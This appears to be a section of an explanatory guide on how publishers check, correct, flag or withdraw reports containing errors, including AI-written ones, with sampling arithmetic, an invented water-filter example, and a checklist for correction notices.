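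The random check in step 4 can reveal that a report has many errors, but a report that passes may still have some. Suppose someone checks 30 of a report's 200 claims at random. If 10% of the 200 are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 21%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore good evidence that fewer than one claim in ten is wrong, but the report could still have ten or more errors. If the sample turns up several new errors with different causes, the publisher should withdraw the report, because correcting only the errors found would leave many others.

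An invented reference deserves a larger sample than a typing error or a wrong sign, since it is stronger evidence of carelessness.

### One report with three problems

To see how the steps fit together, suppose that readers of the invented report on water filters send in three objections on the same day, and that no journal has retracted Trial A. A side table gives the filter's weight as 4 kilograms, but the manufacturer lists 14. The report cites Trial A for a 30% fall in diarrhoea, but the trial measured bacteria in the water, not illness. Finally, an official believes that the health survey counted some of the district's 10,000 households twice, which the survey team denies.

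| Problem | Response if it were the only one | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight in a side table | Correct | No other claim uses the weight |
| No support for the 30% figure | Withdraw and replace | The cases prevented and the cost per case both depend on it |
| Disputed household survey | Flag | The objection is credible, and neither side has proved its case |

If all three objections arrive at once, the publisher should flag the whole report on the first day, because one of them concerns the recommendation itself. Reading Trial A settles that objection within the hour. Without the 30% figure, the advice to buy the filters no longer follows, so the publisher withdraws the report and doesn't need to wait for the survey dispute to end.

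The replacement can use the estimates based on Trial B, which are 1,500 cases prevented a year at about $133 per case. It also lists the correct weight and has a flag on the number of households.

Software that follows the recorded dependencies would extend the flag to both new figures, since both use the survey. A person can then remove it from the cost per case and keep it on the number of cases. If there were really only 5,000 households, the filters would prevent 750 cases instead of 1,500, but the district would also buy half as many filters. The cost per case would stay at about $133, provided that each household still has about one case a year. The district should decide whether preventing a case is worth $133, and it may well decide differently than it would have at $67.

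### What a notice should contain

In *Alternative Fuels, Repowering and Energy Transition Study Updated*, the Hawaiʻi State Energy Office gave a good notice of its own error, which did not involve AI. It explained that a misplaced parenthesis had made a spreadsheet use the price of natural gas instead of the price of fuel oil, so the study had underestimated the fuel savings from switching to gas. Readers learn what was wrong, why, and in which direction the error changed the result. Knowing the direction helps even those who never open the new version, because it shows whether a decision based on the old one was too optimistic or too cautious.

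A notice about an AI-written report should contain:

- the report's title, identifier and version, with the dates of the faulty version and of the notice
- each wrong sentence, quoted, with its replacement or a request to stop using it
- the conclusions that change, and the direction in which the error had pushed them
- the cause, including which AI tool did which task, if anyone knows
- what the publisher has checked since the error came to light, and what it has not
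- who decided on the response, and whether that person also wrote the report
- the date of the next update and an address for further objections
- the report's status in a form that software can read, repeated in plain text at the top of the document

Naming the AI tool and its task lets other users of that tool look for the same mistake. Deloitte's corrected report disclosed an AI tool that the department had approved for analysing code, but HRD's account indicates that the report did not disclose the use of AI on the citations. A reader could easily have concluded that the approved tool had caused the errors.

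The publisher should also admit what it has not checked. Roberts's first correction would have misled fewer people if he had written that he had fixed one price but not yet reviewed the others.
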